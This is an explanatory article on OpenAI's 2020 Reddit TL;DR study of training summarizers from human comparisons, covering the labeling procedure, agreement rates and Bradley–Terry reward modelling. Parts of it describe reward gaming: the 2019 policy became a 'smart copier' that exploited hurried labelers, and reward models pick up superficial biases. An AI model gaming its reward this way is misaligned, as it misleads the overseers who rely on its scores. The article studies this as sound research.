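# Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback: The 2020 Reddit TL;DR Study

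## What the study set out to do

*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, published in September 2020 by Stiennon, Ouyang and seven colleagues at OpenAI, is about training a language model with people's judgments of its output. The study used posts from the discussion site Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Researchers usually built summarizers by training a model to imitate summaries like these. Stiennon and colleagues argued that imitation is the wrong goal. They tested an alternative, in which people chose the better of two summaries and the model was trained on their choices.

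A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Pretraining adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, in this case 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a narrow set of examples, here posts followed by their reference summaries, which are the human-written summaries that come with the dataset. The result is a supervised model.

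### The trouble with imitation

For a post x whose reference summary consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, supervised fine-tuning minimizes

loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Each term in the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token the human wrote. If the next word in the reference is "nervous" and the model gives it 30%, the loss at that step is −log 0.3, about 1.2, whether the other 70% goes to "anxious", a harmless synonym, or "married", an invented fact.

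The loss also treats every reference summary as equally worth copying, so a model that fits the data perfectly will write careless summaries about as often as Reddit posters do. News datasets also contain flawed examples. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) examined CNN/DM, the standard dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles with the sites' own highlights as summaries. They found links to other stories, leftover web code and other stray material in about 4% of the test examples and 6% of the validation examples, but in under 0.5% of the training examples. Even a clean reference reflects only one person's choice of what matters. The same team had people summarize 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, and at least three of five people agreed on fewer than one sentence per article.

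Another problem is that in training the model always continues text that a human wrote, but in use it continues its own. An early mistake can therefore lead it into text unlike anything it trained on. Searching for the most probable summary as a whole helps somewhat, but it introduces repetition and other oddities.

These complaints are not equally damaging, because better examples would answer the one about careless references. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to collect enough high-quality summaries to try this. The study therefore compares human feedback with imitation of Reddit posters. It does not test how human feedback would fare against imitation of skilled, well-paid summarizers.

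The paper illustrates the task with a post that the researchers chose because it was short. A 20-year-old man has his first ever date the next day, although he once had a girlfriend for three years. He met the woman at a festival a few days earlier, they will cycle half an hour to the beach, it will be too cool to swim, and he wants tips. His own TL;DR describes him as "terrified" and begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which a stranger would take to mean that he is newly single. The supervised model's summary is accurate but flat. It covers the beach date with a girl he met recently and the question of what to bring, but omits that this is his first date. The human-feedback model's summary includes the first date, the cycling, the nerves and the request for tips, along with an unnecessary "Thanks!" It is the longest of the three, and length accounts for part of the study's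 result.

### The trouble with ROUGE

Researchers in 2020 mostly scored summarizers with ROUGE, a family of automatic measures that count how many words, or runs of words, a summary shares with a reference summary. The reference for the beach post has 21 words. The supervised summary and the human-feedback summary each share eleven of them, including "to", "the" and "a". The two therefore get nearly the same score when ROUGE counts single words, with the longer summary slightly lower because of its length.

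The matches have to be exact, as Kryściński and colleagues note, so a paraphrase gets no credit. They also give an example of the opposite failure. An article reported that a teacher named Brady Olson had tackled a student who opened fire at a school, but a model's summary identified Olson as the shooter. Every word of the false sentence appears in the article's opening lines, so counting words would not reveal the error.

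In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DM articles. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.26 and 0.29 depending on the version of ROUGE. More than half of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE were not good according to the raters. Böhm and colleagues accept that ROUGE ranks whole systems fairly well when its scores are averaged over many documents, but this is little help for training, which adjusts a model one summary at a time.

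Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE becomes a worse predictor of human preference as summaries improve. The summary people preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time when both summaries came from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, when both came from the human-feedback model. The supervised model's log probability, which imitation maximizes, matched people's preferences half the time or less on pairs from the human-feedback models.

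Later work has mostly strengthened the case against ROUGE. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked again at comparisons between whole systems, where ROUGE had seemed reliable. When they compared only pairs of systems whose scores were as close as they usually are in published comparisons, their best estimate of the correlation with human judgment was near 0. *References Matter* (2025) reports weak or no correlation on individual summaries, and lower correlations for the output of large language models than for that of older systems. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic text measures, finds that studies of this kind often report no correlation or inconsistent ones. ROUGE is still easy to compute and can identify a really bad system, but it is a poor target for a model to maximize.

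### The procedure in brief

The alternative starts from a supervised model and a set of Reddit posts. For each post, the researchers collect summaries from several sources, including the current model, earlier models and the poster's own TL;DR, and hire labelers to compare them in pairs and choose the better one. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, higher for summaries that labelers would tend to prefer. They then train the summarizer, now called the policy, with reinforcement learning. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the supervised model, because the reward model's scores are unreliable on text unlike anything the labelers saw. The researchers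 can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's summaries and repeat the process.

The study's main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which people preferred a model's summary to the reference summary. A human-feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) reached 61%, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times larger.

### Two forerunners from 2019

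Böhm and colleagues had already used this approach. Besides testing ROUGE against their 2,500 rated summaries, they used the ratings to train a small network on top of a pretrained text encoder. The network predicted ratings from the article and the summary alone, without a reference summary. They tried predicting the ratings directly and predicting only which of two summaries was rated higher, and the second method worked slightly better. The learned score's correlation with human ratings was about 0.5, well above ROUGE's.

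They then trained the same summarizer twice, once with ROUGE as the reward and once with the learned score. Readers rated the learned-reward version higher on 75% of the articles and the ROUGE version higher on 15%, even though the ROUGE version had higher ROUGE scores. The test used only 20 articles and three readers, so the percentages are only rough estimates. The summaries also still contained factual errors. In one article, Manny Pacquiao promised to be punctual after Floyd Mayweather turned up late for a workout, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. The learned reward affected only which sentences the system selected. A separately trained component reworded them, and it presumably introduced the error.

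The closer precedent came from OpenAI itself in the same month, and six of its eight authors also worked on the 2020 paper. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers picked the best of four summaries about 60,000 times for the main models. The team collected these labels online, meaning that labelers judged fresh output from the current policy throughout training, and retrained the reward model as the labels came in.

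The labelers preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. The researchers did not believe the summaries were that good, because the model had become what they called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, with some skill at skipping greetings and other preamble. The labelers liked a trivial baseline, the first three sentences of the text, even better.

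OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that accompanied the paper, attributes the copying to the instructions, which told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. A copied sentence is almost always true and is quick to check, so a labeler in a hurry could simply choose whatever was copied. The researchers thought the reference summaries were accurate and captured the point of the texts better. On the Reddit task, two researchers chose the same summary out of four about 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeler did so only 38% of the time, where chance would give 25%. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 46% for researchers and labelers, which the appendix lists as the agreement between two labelers.) The reward model had fitted the labelers' choices well enough, but the labelers had been applying a different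 standard from the one the researchers had in mind.

Online collection made poor labeling hard to catch. Labelers had to return labels within about half an hour, and by the time anyone identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers had already been used to train the reward model.

### What changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues replaced the continuous stream of comparisons with large batches. After each batch, they retrained on all the comparisons collected so far and sampled summaries for the next batch from newer models. The 2019 team had proposed batches as a compromise, because labels gathered only on the original model's output had led to poor summaries. With batches, people still judge the output of improved models, and researchers have time to inspect the labels before training on them.

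The researchers also managed the labeling. According to OpenAI's announcement of the study, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, so they did not earn more by rushing. The researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls with individual labelers and kept checking how often the labelers' choices matched their own.

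The 2020 study used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. It also gave PPO's value function, which estimates the reward a partly written summary will eventually receive, its own network separate from the policy. This kept the value function's early updates from damaging what the policy had learned in pretraining.

Another, less discussed difference is that the main 2019 models went into reinforcement learning straight from pretraining, while the 2020 policies started from a supervised model. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried starting from a supervised model, and copying on Reddit posts fell from 71% to 6%, so this change could by itself account for much of the disappearance of copying. But only 11 of the 30 summaries they checked from that model were accurate, compared with 26 of 30 from the model that copied. Better labels and larger models more likely explain how the 2020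 study got summaries that were both reworded and accurate. The 2020 team changed all of these things together, so nobody can say with much confidence how much each contributed.

### The team and its motive

OpenAI's Reflection team, led by Paul Christiano, did the work. The order of the paper's first four authors was randomized, and Nisan Stiennon's name came first.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" cites longer-term concerns about AI safety as part of its motivation, specifically the worry that AI systems may come to pursue something other than what people want. A summarizer that makes things up is a mild case, because the mistake does little harm and anyone can find it by reading the original. The researchers expected more capable systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They thought ordinary software already had the problem of optimizing a convenient stand-in for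 the real goal, and cited YouTube recommendations that promote clickbait. Summarization suited a first attempt because its quality is hard to define in a formula, yet a person with the post at hand can judge it in a few minutes. The researchers wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks where people cannot easily judge quality, and one approach they suggested was to train other AI systems to help people do so.

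## Preparing the posts and collecting human comparisons

### From 3 million posts to 123,169

The posts came from a collection that Michael Völske and three colleagues assembled in 2017 from Reddit posts whose writers had added a TL;DR. Stiennon and colleagues counted about 3 million posts in it, while the copy hosted on Hugging Face has 3,848,330 texts with summaries. They preferred it to the news dataset CNN/DM, where copying an article's opening sentences already works very well as a summary. About 4% of the collection passed all their filters.

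The researchers first deleted nearly 20,000 exact duplicates and dropped comments on other people's posts. They kept only posts from subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, that a general reader could follow. The training set includes 29 of these subreddits. They dropped posts whose titles began with "Edit" or "Update", since these usually continue an earlier post and make little sense alone. They also used rough rules to screen out posts about subjects such as graphic sex and suicide, and removed posts longer than 512 tokens, which would not fit in the models' input. This left 287,790 posts.

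Reinforcement learning can use any of these posts because the reward model scores the policy's summaries without a reference summary. Supervised fine-tuning needs good summaries to imitate, so the researchers removed TL;DRs that began with "Edit", "Update" or "P.S.", contained too much profanity, or were shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48. This cut the set by more than half, to 123,169 posts. The researchers held out about 5% of each set for testing.

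The length limit, very roughly 18 to 36 words, matters most for the later results. Someone comparing a long summary with a short one is partly judging how much detail a summary should have, and the study's policies tended to write close to the maximum length. If many reference summaries had been only a few words long, the researchers would have had few pairs of similar length to help them separate quality from length. They had also noticed that TL;DRs of fewer than 16 tokens were usually poor.

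The researchers later checked the filter with their reward model, which on average scored the rejected summaries more than 0.5 lower than the ones they kept. The scores are on a log-odds scale, so a gap of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring summary odds of e^0.5, or about 1.6 to 1, and it should win about 62% of comparisons. The check is not independent, because the reward model was trained on judgments from labelers who liked longer summaries and would have scored the short ones lower anyway. Still, the filter probably made the reference summaries somewhat harder for the models to beat than the average Reddit TL;DR.

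About two thirds of the remaining posts are about relationships. The forum r/relationships supplies 54% of the training set, and three smaller forums on dating, breakups and relationship advice bring the share to 65%. Another 13% come from r/AskReddit, a general question forum, and 7% from r/tifu, where people admit to mistakes. Cooking accounts for 114 posts. The researchers acknowledged that the range of topics was narrow, but were somewhat reassured by the models' later performance on news. The mix of topics also affects what makes a good summary, since most of these posts describe a personal dilemma and ask strangers for advice.

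The model's input was the subreddit's name, the title and the post, followed by "TL;DR:". If this exceeded 512 tokens, the program cut the post at a line break. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of the study, shows a 519-token example cut to 449 tokens by removing the last paragraph, which contained the end of the story.

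### The supervised models

Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models of four sizes, with 1.3, 3, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model went through the 116,722 training examples once, in batches of 128, so it received only about 900 updates. They tried at least seven values of the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. To check that the procedure was competitive, they also used it to fine-tune the 6.7-billion-parameter model on CNN/DM, where its ROUGE scores were slightly above the best from mid-2019.

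The researchers stored the supervised models' parameters at lower numerical precision than those of the human-feedback models, and forgot to correct for this in the final evaluation. They estimate that the higher precision would have helped the supervised models less than making them 20% larger, which is too little to matter in a comparison between models that differ tenfold in size.

To write a summary, a model turns its raw score for each possible next token into a probability. The raw scores are first divided by a number, the temperature T:

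probability of a token ∝ exp(score / T)

At temperature T = 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. As T approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1. The researchers used T = 0 for every model in the final evaluation because it performed better than higher temperatures and nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens.

A model at temperature 0 writes the same summary of a post every time, so collecting comparisons between two summaries from the same model requires a higher temperature. Many of the samples in the released data are labeled with a temperature of 0.7. The earliest comparisons used a 750-million-parameter model, which was smaller than any in the final evaluation.

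### How labelers made a comparison

The researchers first did many comparisons themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then wrote instructions for a larger group.

The roughly 80 contractors came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers started with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

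In the real task, a labeler first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean, which the researchers called a "naive interpretation". This step was meant to expose gaps in a vague summary that someone who had just read the post could easily fill in without noticing. The labeler then read the post and rated the pair on a 9-point scale, from confident that summary A was better to confident that summary B was better.

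One of the records released by Stiennon and colleagues shows how this worked. A driver in the Netherlands had collided with a car that he believed was speeding, and asked r/legaladvice how to get an investigation. An early human-feedback model summarized this as "car accident caused me 2-3m damage to my car", followed by a phrase about driving too fast that left unclear who had done so. (In the post, "2-3m" is the distance the car slid, in meters.) In a note on this summary, the labeler asked whether fast driving caused the accident. On the poster's own TL;DR, the labeler wrote "Unclear what happened." After reading the post, the labeler chose the poster's TL;DR and marked 8 on the scale. Labelers could later edit their notes, so the notes are not a perfect record of first impressions.

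Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. This let the researchers measure how often labelers agreed and show them where they disagreed. The researchers occasionally answered some of the questions themselves. They dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

Labelers' standards can also shift over months, as new people join and experienced ones develop habits. To detect this, the researchers included comparisons between supervised summaries and reference summaries in most batches. A change in how often labelers preferred one kind would have shown that their standards were changing. The rate stayed the same, within noise. This check would miss a change that affected both kinds of summary equally, such as growing indifference to clumsy style.

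### What counted as a good summary

The researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. Their instructions listed six criteria, with the weightier ones generally nearer the top:

1. Essence: does the summary represent the post well?
2. Clarity: is it easy to read and clearly expressed?
3. Accuracy: does it give the same information as the post?
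4. Purpose: does it do what the post was trying to do, such as ask for advice?
5. Concision: is it short and to the point?
6. Style: does it sound like the post?

The instructions had no fixed rule for weighing one criterion against another, so labelers had to learn how from practice and feedback. Because accuracy was only one criterion, and third on the list, labelers could still prefer a summary that contained a false statement. The researchers were stricter when they asked labelers to rate accuracy separately, from 1 to 7. A summary with any statement that the post did not support, however small, could score at most 5.

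A comparison from r/weddingplanning shows how hard the trade-off could be. A woman writes that she is going to look at wedding dresses on Friday. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid she will cry about it while trying on dresses and offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. She is also having trouble with her bridal party, because her best friend lives in another state and has little time, and her sister, whom she is not close to, expects to be maid of honor.

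Summary A mentions doubts about whether to try on dresses and whether the bridal party can get things done. Summary B mentions only that the poster expects to "turn into a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers considered A inaccurate because she never says she is unsure about trying on dresses. They considered B accurate but thought it missed the general point of the post. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

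Neither summary mentions her mother, who is the reason for the anxiety. A labeler can reasonably choose A for covering both of her problems, if they give most weight to essence, or B if they care more about accuracy. Two of these seven labelers picked at random would agree only 43% of the time. The researchers chose this example from ten on which labelers had disagreed, so it is harder than most, but similar disagreements also lower the agreement figures for the whole dataset.

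### How often people agreed

The researchers measured agreement as the share of comparisons on which two people chose the same summary, leaving out those where either person had no preference. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The margins are one standard error.

| Who | Which comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers with researchers | Pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model | 77% ± 2 |
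| Researchers with each other | The same kind of pairs | 73% ± 4 |
| Labelers with researchers | All training comparisons (estimate) | 73% ± 3 |
| Labelers with each other | All training comparisons | 72% |
| Majority of three labelers with researchers | Training comparisons with enough shared labels | 77% |

The first two rows suggest that, on these pairs, a trained labeler agreed with a researcher about as often as another researcher did. The labelers' agreement rate was 4 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.5. The labelers of 2019 had agreed with researchers much less often.

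Agreement depended heavily on which summaries were being compared. The least proficient labelers, comparing two random samples from the same reinforcement-learning policy, agreed with researchers about 65% of the time. The most proficient, comparing a supervised summary with a reference summary, agreed with them about 85% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% to 80% of the time, and about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Either one person had missed something or the researchers were good at persuading each other, so most of their disagreements were probably not fixed differences in taste.

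A simple model helps in reading the other figures. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, and that each person finds it with probability p, independently of everyone else. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If agreement is 72%, p is about 0.83. The majority of three labelers is then right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92%. It should agree with a single researcher about 78% of the time. The observed agreement was 77%, up from 72% for a single labeler. On this model about one label in six was wrong, fewer than a 72% agreement rate might suggest. The model is too simple, since some pairs were much harder than others and the wedding-dress pair may not have a right answer.

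Although taking the majority of several labels helped, the researchers usually collected only one label per comparison. The training set took thousands of hours of labeling, and with three labels per pair, the same hours would have covered about a third as many pairs.

The researchers also tried discarding doubtful labels, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that labelers had marked as low-confidence were less useful than the others but still worth keeping. Excluding the labelers who agreed less often with the researchers did not help either.

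This makes sense if the errors are mostly random. If labelers choose correctly 60% of the time on a certain kind of close pair, correct labels outnumber wrong ones six to four, so together they still move the reward model slightly in the right direction. Discarding them would lose that weak but useful signal.

The reproduction by Huang and colleagues offers some support. Their largest reward model agreed with about 80% of the held-out labels marked 1 and 77% of those marked 9, but only 58% to 59% of those marked 4 or 6, next to the middle of the scale. Even the least confident labels, in other words, were somewhat predictable. (Huang and colleagues took 1 to mean very low confidence and were puzzled that their model did so well there. The puzzle disappears if 1 and 9 are the two confident ends of the scale, as the description of the task implies.)

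Stiennon and colleagues used confidence to select labels only when choosing between finished reward models. For each labeler, they worked out how confident a label had to be for them to expect 80% agreement with a researcher, and they used only labels above that threshold.

### Whose judgment the labels record

Twenty-one labelers, about a quarter of the total, answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 62% were women, 43% were white and 24% were Southeast Asian. By nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Two thirds were under 40, none was 60 or older, and about 85% had a university degree. The survey was optional, so the other labelers may have been quite different.

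The labelers' backgrounds probably mattered less than they would in an opinion poll, because the researchers decided what a good summary was, trained labelers to apply that standard and dismissed those who applied it worst. High agreement therefore shows that the labelers had learned the standard, but not that it was right or that the people who wrote the posts would have shared it.

Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, but warned that researchers' labels would probably be the wrong "gold standard" for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. In those cases, they wrote, people from the affected groups should help define good behavior and be among the labelers. OpenAI added in its announcement that the method can train a model toward behavior that someone has already defined but cannot determine what that behavior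 should be.

### What went into the batches

Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward models on the growing pool of comparisons. They report 10,790 comparisons for the first generation, 41,914 for the second, 47,145 for the third and 64,709 for the fourth.

In about half of the first generation's data, labelers compared the poster's TL;DR with a summary from the 750-million-parameter supervised model. In the rest, they compared two summaries from that model. The second generation added summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and some best-of-N summaries, each chosen from several samples because a reward model scored it highest. The third generation was the first to include summaries from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The fourth included summaries from policies that had moved considerably further from the supervised model.

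About 44% of the comparisons in the final set include a reference summary, while only about 23% include a summary from a reinforcement-learning policy. More than half of that 23% compare two summaries from the same policy. The final reward models therefore trained mostly on ordinary summaries and much less on the kind a strongly optimized policy writes.

The researchers had no overall plan for this mixture and chose whatever seemed best at the time. They thought a simpler, more systematic approach would probably give similar results. Because the instructions, labelers and models all changed along the way, the dataset is poorly suited to measuring how much each kind of comparison contributed.

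### Why there are two totals

Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 comparisons in their dataset, both in the paper and in the notes to the released data. The breakdown adds up to 123 fewer, and they do not explain the difference. But when Huang and colleagues trained on the released data, its training portion contained 92,858 comparisons, about 43% more than the reported total.

Both breakdowns contain the same 46 pairings of summary sources, such as a reference summary against one from the first supervised model. Huang and colleagues also found a 47th, with 5,614 comparisons between two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model. The original breakdown omits this pairing, which accounts for about a fifth of the gap.

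The rest comes from higher counts for the same 46 pairings. For example, the original breakdown lists 12,779 comparisons between reference summaries and the second supervised model, while the released data contains 18,065. The counts for some small pairings hardly changed.

The shared pool of questions is one likely cause. The released files have a separate line for each labeler's answer, while the 2020 team may have counted each question once. If 10% to 20% of answers came from the shared pool and many people answered each question, the released data would be about 11% to 25% larger. Many of the pairings grew by roughly that much, but the biggest ones grew by 40% to 50%, so there must be another cause too. The researchers mention cleaning the data as the project went on, so the released files may include labels they had removed before training. Neither team explains the difference. Counting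 the distinct questions in the released files would show how much of it comes from repeated answers.

The figure to use for the 2020 reward models is 64,832 labels. Reward models trained on the released data have had more, but some of the extra labels may be repeated answers to the same questions, which add less information than answers to new ones.

### What labels like these reward and miss

Later researchers have questioned how well such labels measure quality, and often worry that people may prefer confident, fluent text even when it is wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this among the common errors in preference data and recommends checking facts, using expert labelers or supplying source documents.

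The 2020 labelers could consult the source, so they were better placed to catch errors than someone judging a chatbot's answer from memory. But they still had to notice the errors and give them enough weight when choosing a summary. In the wedding-dress example, the majority chose the summary that the researchers considered inaccurate.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold such preferences. Fifty people chose the better of two AI replies and then explained their choice on another page. On a fifth of the trials, this page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed every one they were given. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The page then showed the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in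 the night sky after the moon and the sun, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

This mainly shows that people can defend an answer they never gave, so explanations written after a choice are weak evidence of the reasons for it. The naive interpretations from the 2020 study are less open to this problem because labelers wrote them before choosing. The finding does not show that the original choices were bad, and in that example the participant had chosen the better reply.

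Wu's participants also agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons between chatbot replies, 56% of the time. The 2020 labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but clear criteria and training plausibly explain some of the gap.

A more basic objection is that some labelers may have no preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion about, or changed their answers when the wording changed. They also examined two datasets of people's ratings of AI output. In their analysis, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

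Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have real preferences when one answer is clearly better. Most comparisons of short summaries, with the post available and agreed criteria, should be closer to that case than to questions about what is harmful. This reasoning doesn't extend to pairs of similar quality. One test that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend is asking the same person the same question again later. Stiennon and colleagues report how often different people agreed, which doesn't show whether a labeler would have given the same answer a month later.

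They also point out that people can each be consistent and still judge different things. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking each person the same question twice would not reveal the difference. The 2020 study's detailed instructions and discussions were a sensible way to guard against such differences, although they worked by getting everyone to adopt the researchers' interpretation.

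The harm done by wrong labels depends on which comparisons are mislabeled. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels. When the reversals were random, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved at about 16% reversed labels for a model with 86 million parameters, and at about 33% for one with 2 billion. When Wu instead chose which 30% of the labels to reverse, reversing the clearest pairs left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed it.

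This need not contradict the 2020 finding that low-confidence labels are worth keeping. Wu reversed every label on the closest pairs, while the 2020 labelers were presumably right more often than wrong on theirs. Random mistakes on close pairs partly cancel out, but if most labelers share a bias, such as favoring the more confident of two similar summaries, the mistakes add up, and collecting more labels from the same people will not correct them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces reward models' bias toward superficial features to their training data and suggests that standard training magnifies small quirks in that data.

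Such problems are also easy to miss. In Wu's experiment, reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

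## Training the reward model

In each comparison, a labeler chose between two summaries of one post. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every summary the policy writes, and there are too many for people to read. The researchers therefore needed a way to use thousands of these choices to score any single summary.

### From choices to scores

Stiennon and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have applied to paired comparisons since 1952. Suppose that every summary of a post has a positive strength s, and that a labeler comparing summaries A and B chooses A with probability

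P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A summary three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons out of four. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number, so write each strength as s = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. It equals 50% when the scores are the same and approaches 100% as A's score rises further above the other score.

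The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the labeler's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

Training lowers the average of this quantity over all the comparisons. A few values show how it behaves.

| Score of chosen summary minus score of rejected one | Predicted probability of the labeler's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |
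| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 |

Each comparison pushes the chosen summary's score up and the other's down, with a strength equal to 1 minus the model's predicted probability that the chosen summary would be preferred. If the model already scores the chosen summary 3 points higher, the strength is only 0.05, so the scores barely change. If it scores the chosen summary 1 point lower, the strength is 0.73.

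If labelers choose summary A in 60% of similar pairs, the average loss is lowest when the gap equals the log odds, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. For the two wedding-dress summaries, on which labelers split four to three, the best-fitting gap is about 0.3. The loss takes into account which summary the labeler chose, but not how confident the labeler was. The model can still learn that some pairs are close in quality, because labelers' choices on similar pairs conflict.

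Bradley–Terry is a strong assumption. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the two score gaps of 1 add up to 2, so the model requires A to beat C 88% of the time. People who weigh accuracy in one comparison and coverage in another may not follow this pattern. A single score can also represent only a compromise between two groups of labelers with opposite tastes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation that is useful because it provides a simple loss. Researchers have mostly accepted this tradeoff. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes Bradley–Terry as the canonical formulation, and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the same loss to train a reward model that compares websites.

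### Why the scores have no natural zero

The loss depends only on the differences between summaries' scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. Training therefore determines these differences but leaves the zero point of the scale arbitrary.

Huang and colleagues showed how arbitrary the zero point of the reward scale is by training their 2.8-billion-parameter reward model four times with different random seeds. Accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, but the average score on the validation summaries had a standard deviation of 2.4, more than enough to turn a typical positive score negative.

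Stiennon and colleagues removed this ambiguity after training by shifting all the scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. In the reproduction, Huang and colleagues ran the model over the reference summaries, computed the mean score and built the correction into the model's last layer. The shift doesn't affect which of two summaries scores higher, but it makes a positive score mean better than a typical reference summary. It also gives a meaning to any fixed reward or penalty the researchers add later.

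However, a single shift can't correct differences between posts. Labelers only compared summaries of the same post, so the loss would also stay the same if every summary of one post gained 5 points. In the examples that Huang and colleagues print, their largest reward model gave −1.7 to the reference summary of a post about unwanted feelings for a friend, and 2.4 to that of a post about running after pregnancy. The second summary may be better, or summaries of that post may score higher regardless of quality, and the comparisons provide no direct way to tell which.

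### Building the model

The reward model began as a copy of the supervised model, which had already been trained to summarize Reddit posts. At each token, this kind of model produces a list of numbers, called its hidden state, which it normally uses to predict the next token. The list has 2,048 entries in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 4,096 in the 6.7-billion-parameter one. The researchers added a final layer, the reward head, that multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results to get a single score.

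The head's weights started as small random numbers, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 in the smaller model. (Huang and colleagues think the paper's formula for this contains a typo. It matches the released code if its second term is a variance, the usual convention, and not a standard deviation.)

For each comparison, the model reads the post with each summary separately and scores it, using the same parameters both times. Only the loss combines the two scores. A model that read both summaries together might judge pairs better, but it couldn't directly score a single summary, as reinforcement learning requires.

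Stiennon and colleagues went through the comparisons once in batches of 64, or about 1,000 updates for the final reward models. They tried at least seven learning rates and chose rates four to six times lower than in supervised fine-tuning. They repeated the training with 3 to 10 random seeds, because the order of the comparisons and the head's starting weights affected the result, and kept the model that did best on comparisons held out for development.

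### Why only the last token counts

The reward head can produce a number from the hidden state at every token, but only the number at the end-of-text token, which marks the end of the summary, is a valid score. The model reads from left to right, so the hidden state after "Been with" contains no information about the rest of the summary. Only the state at the end-of-text token can reflect the whole text. The training loss uses only the number at that position, so the head isn't trained to produce scores anywhere else.

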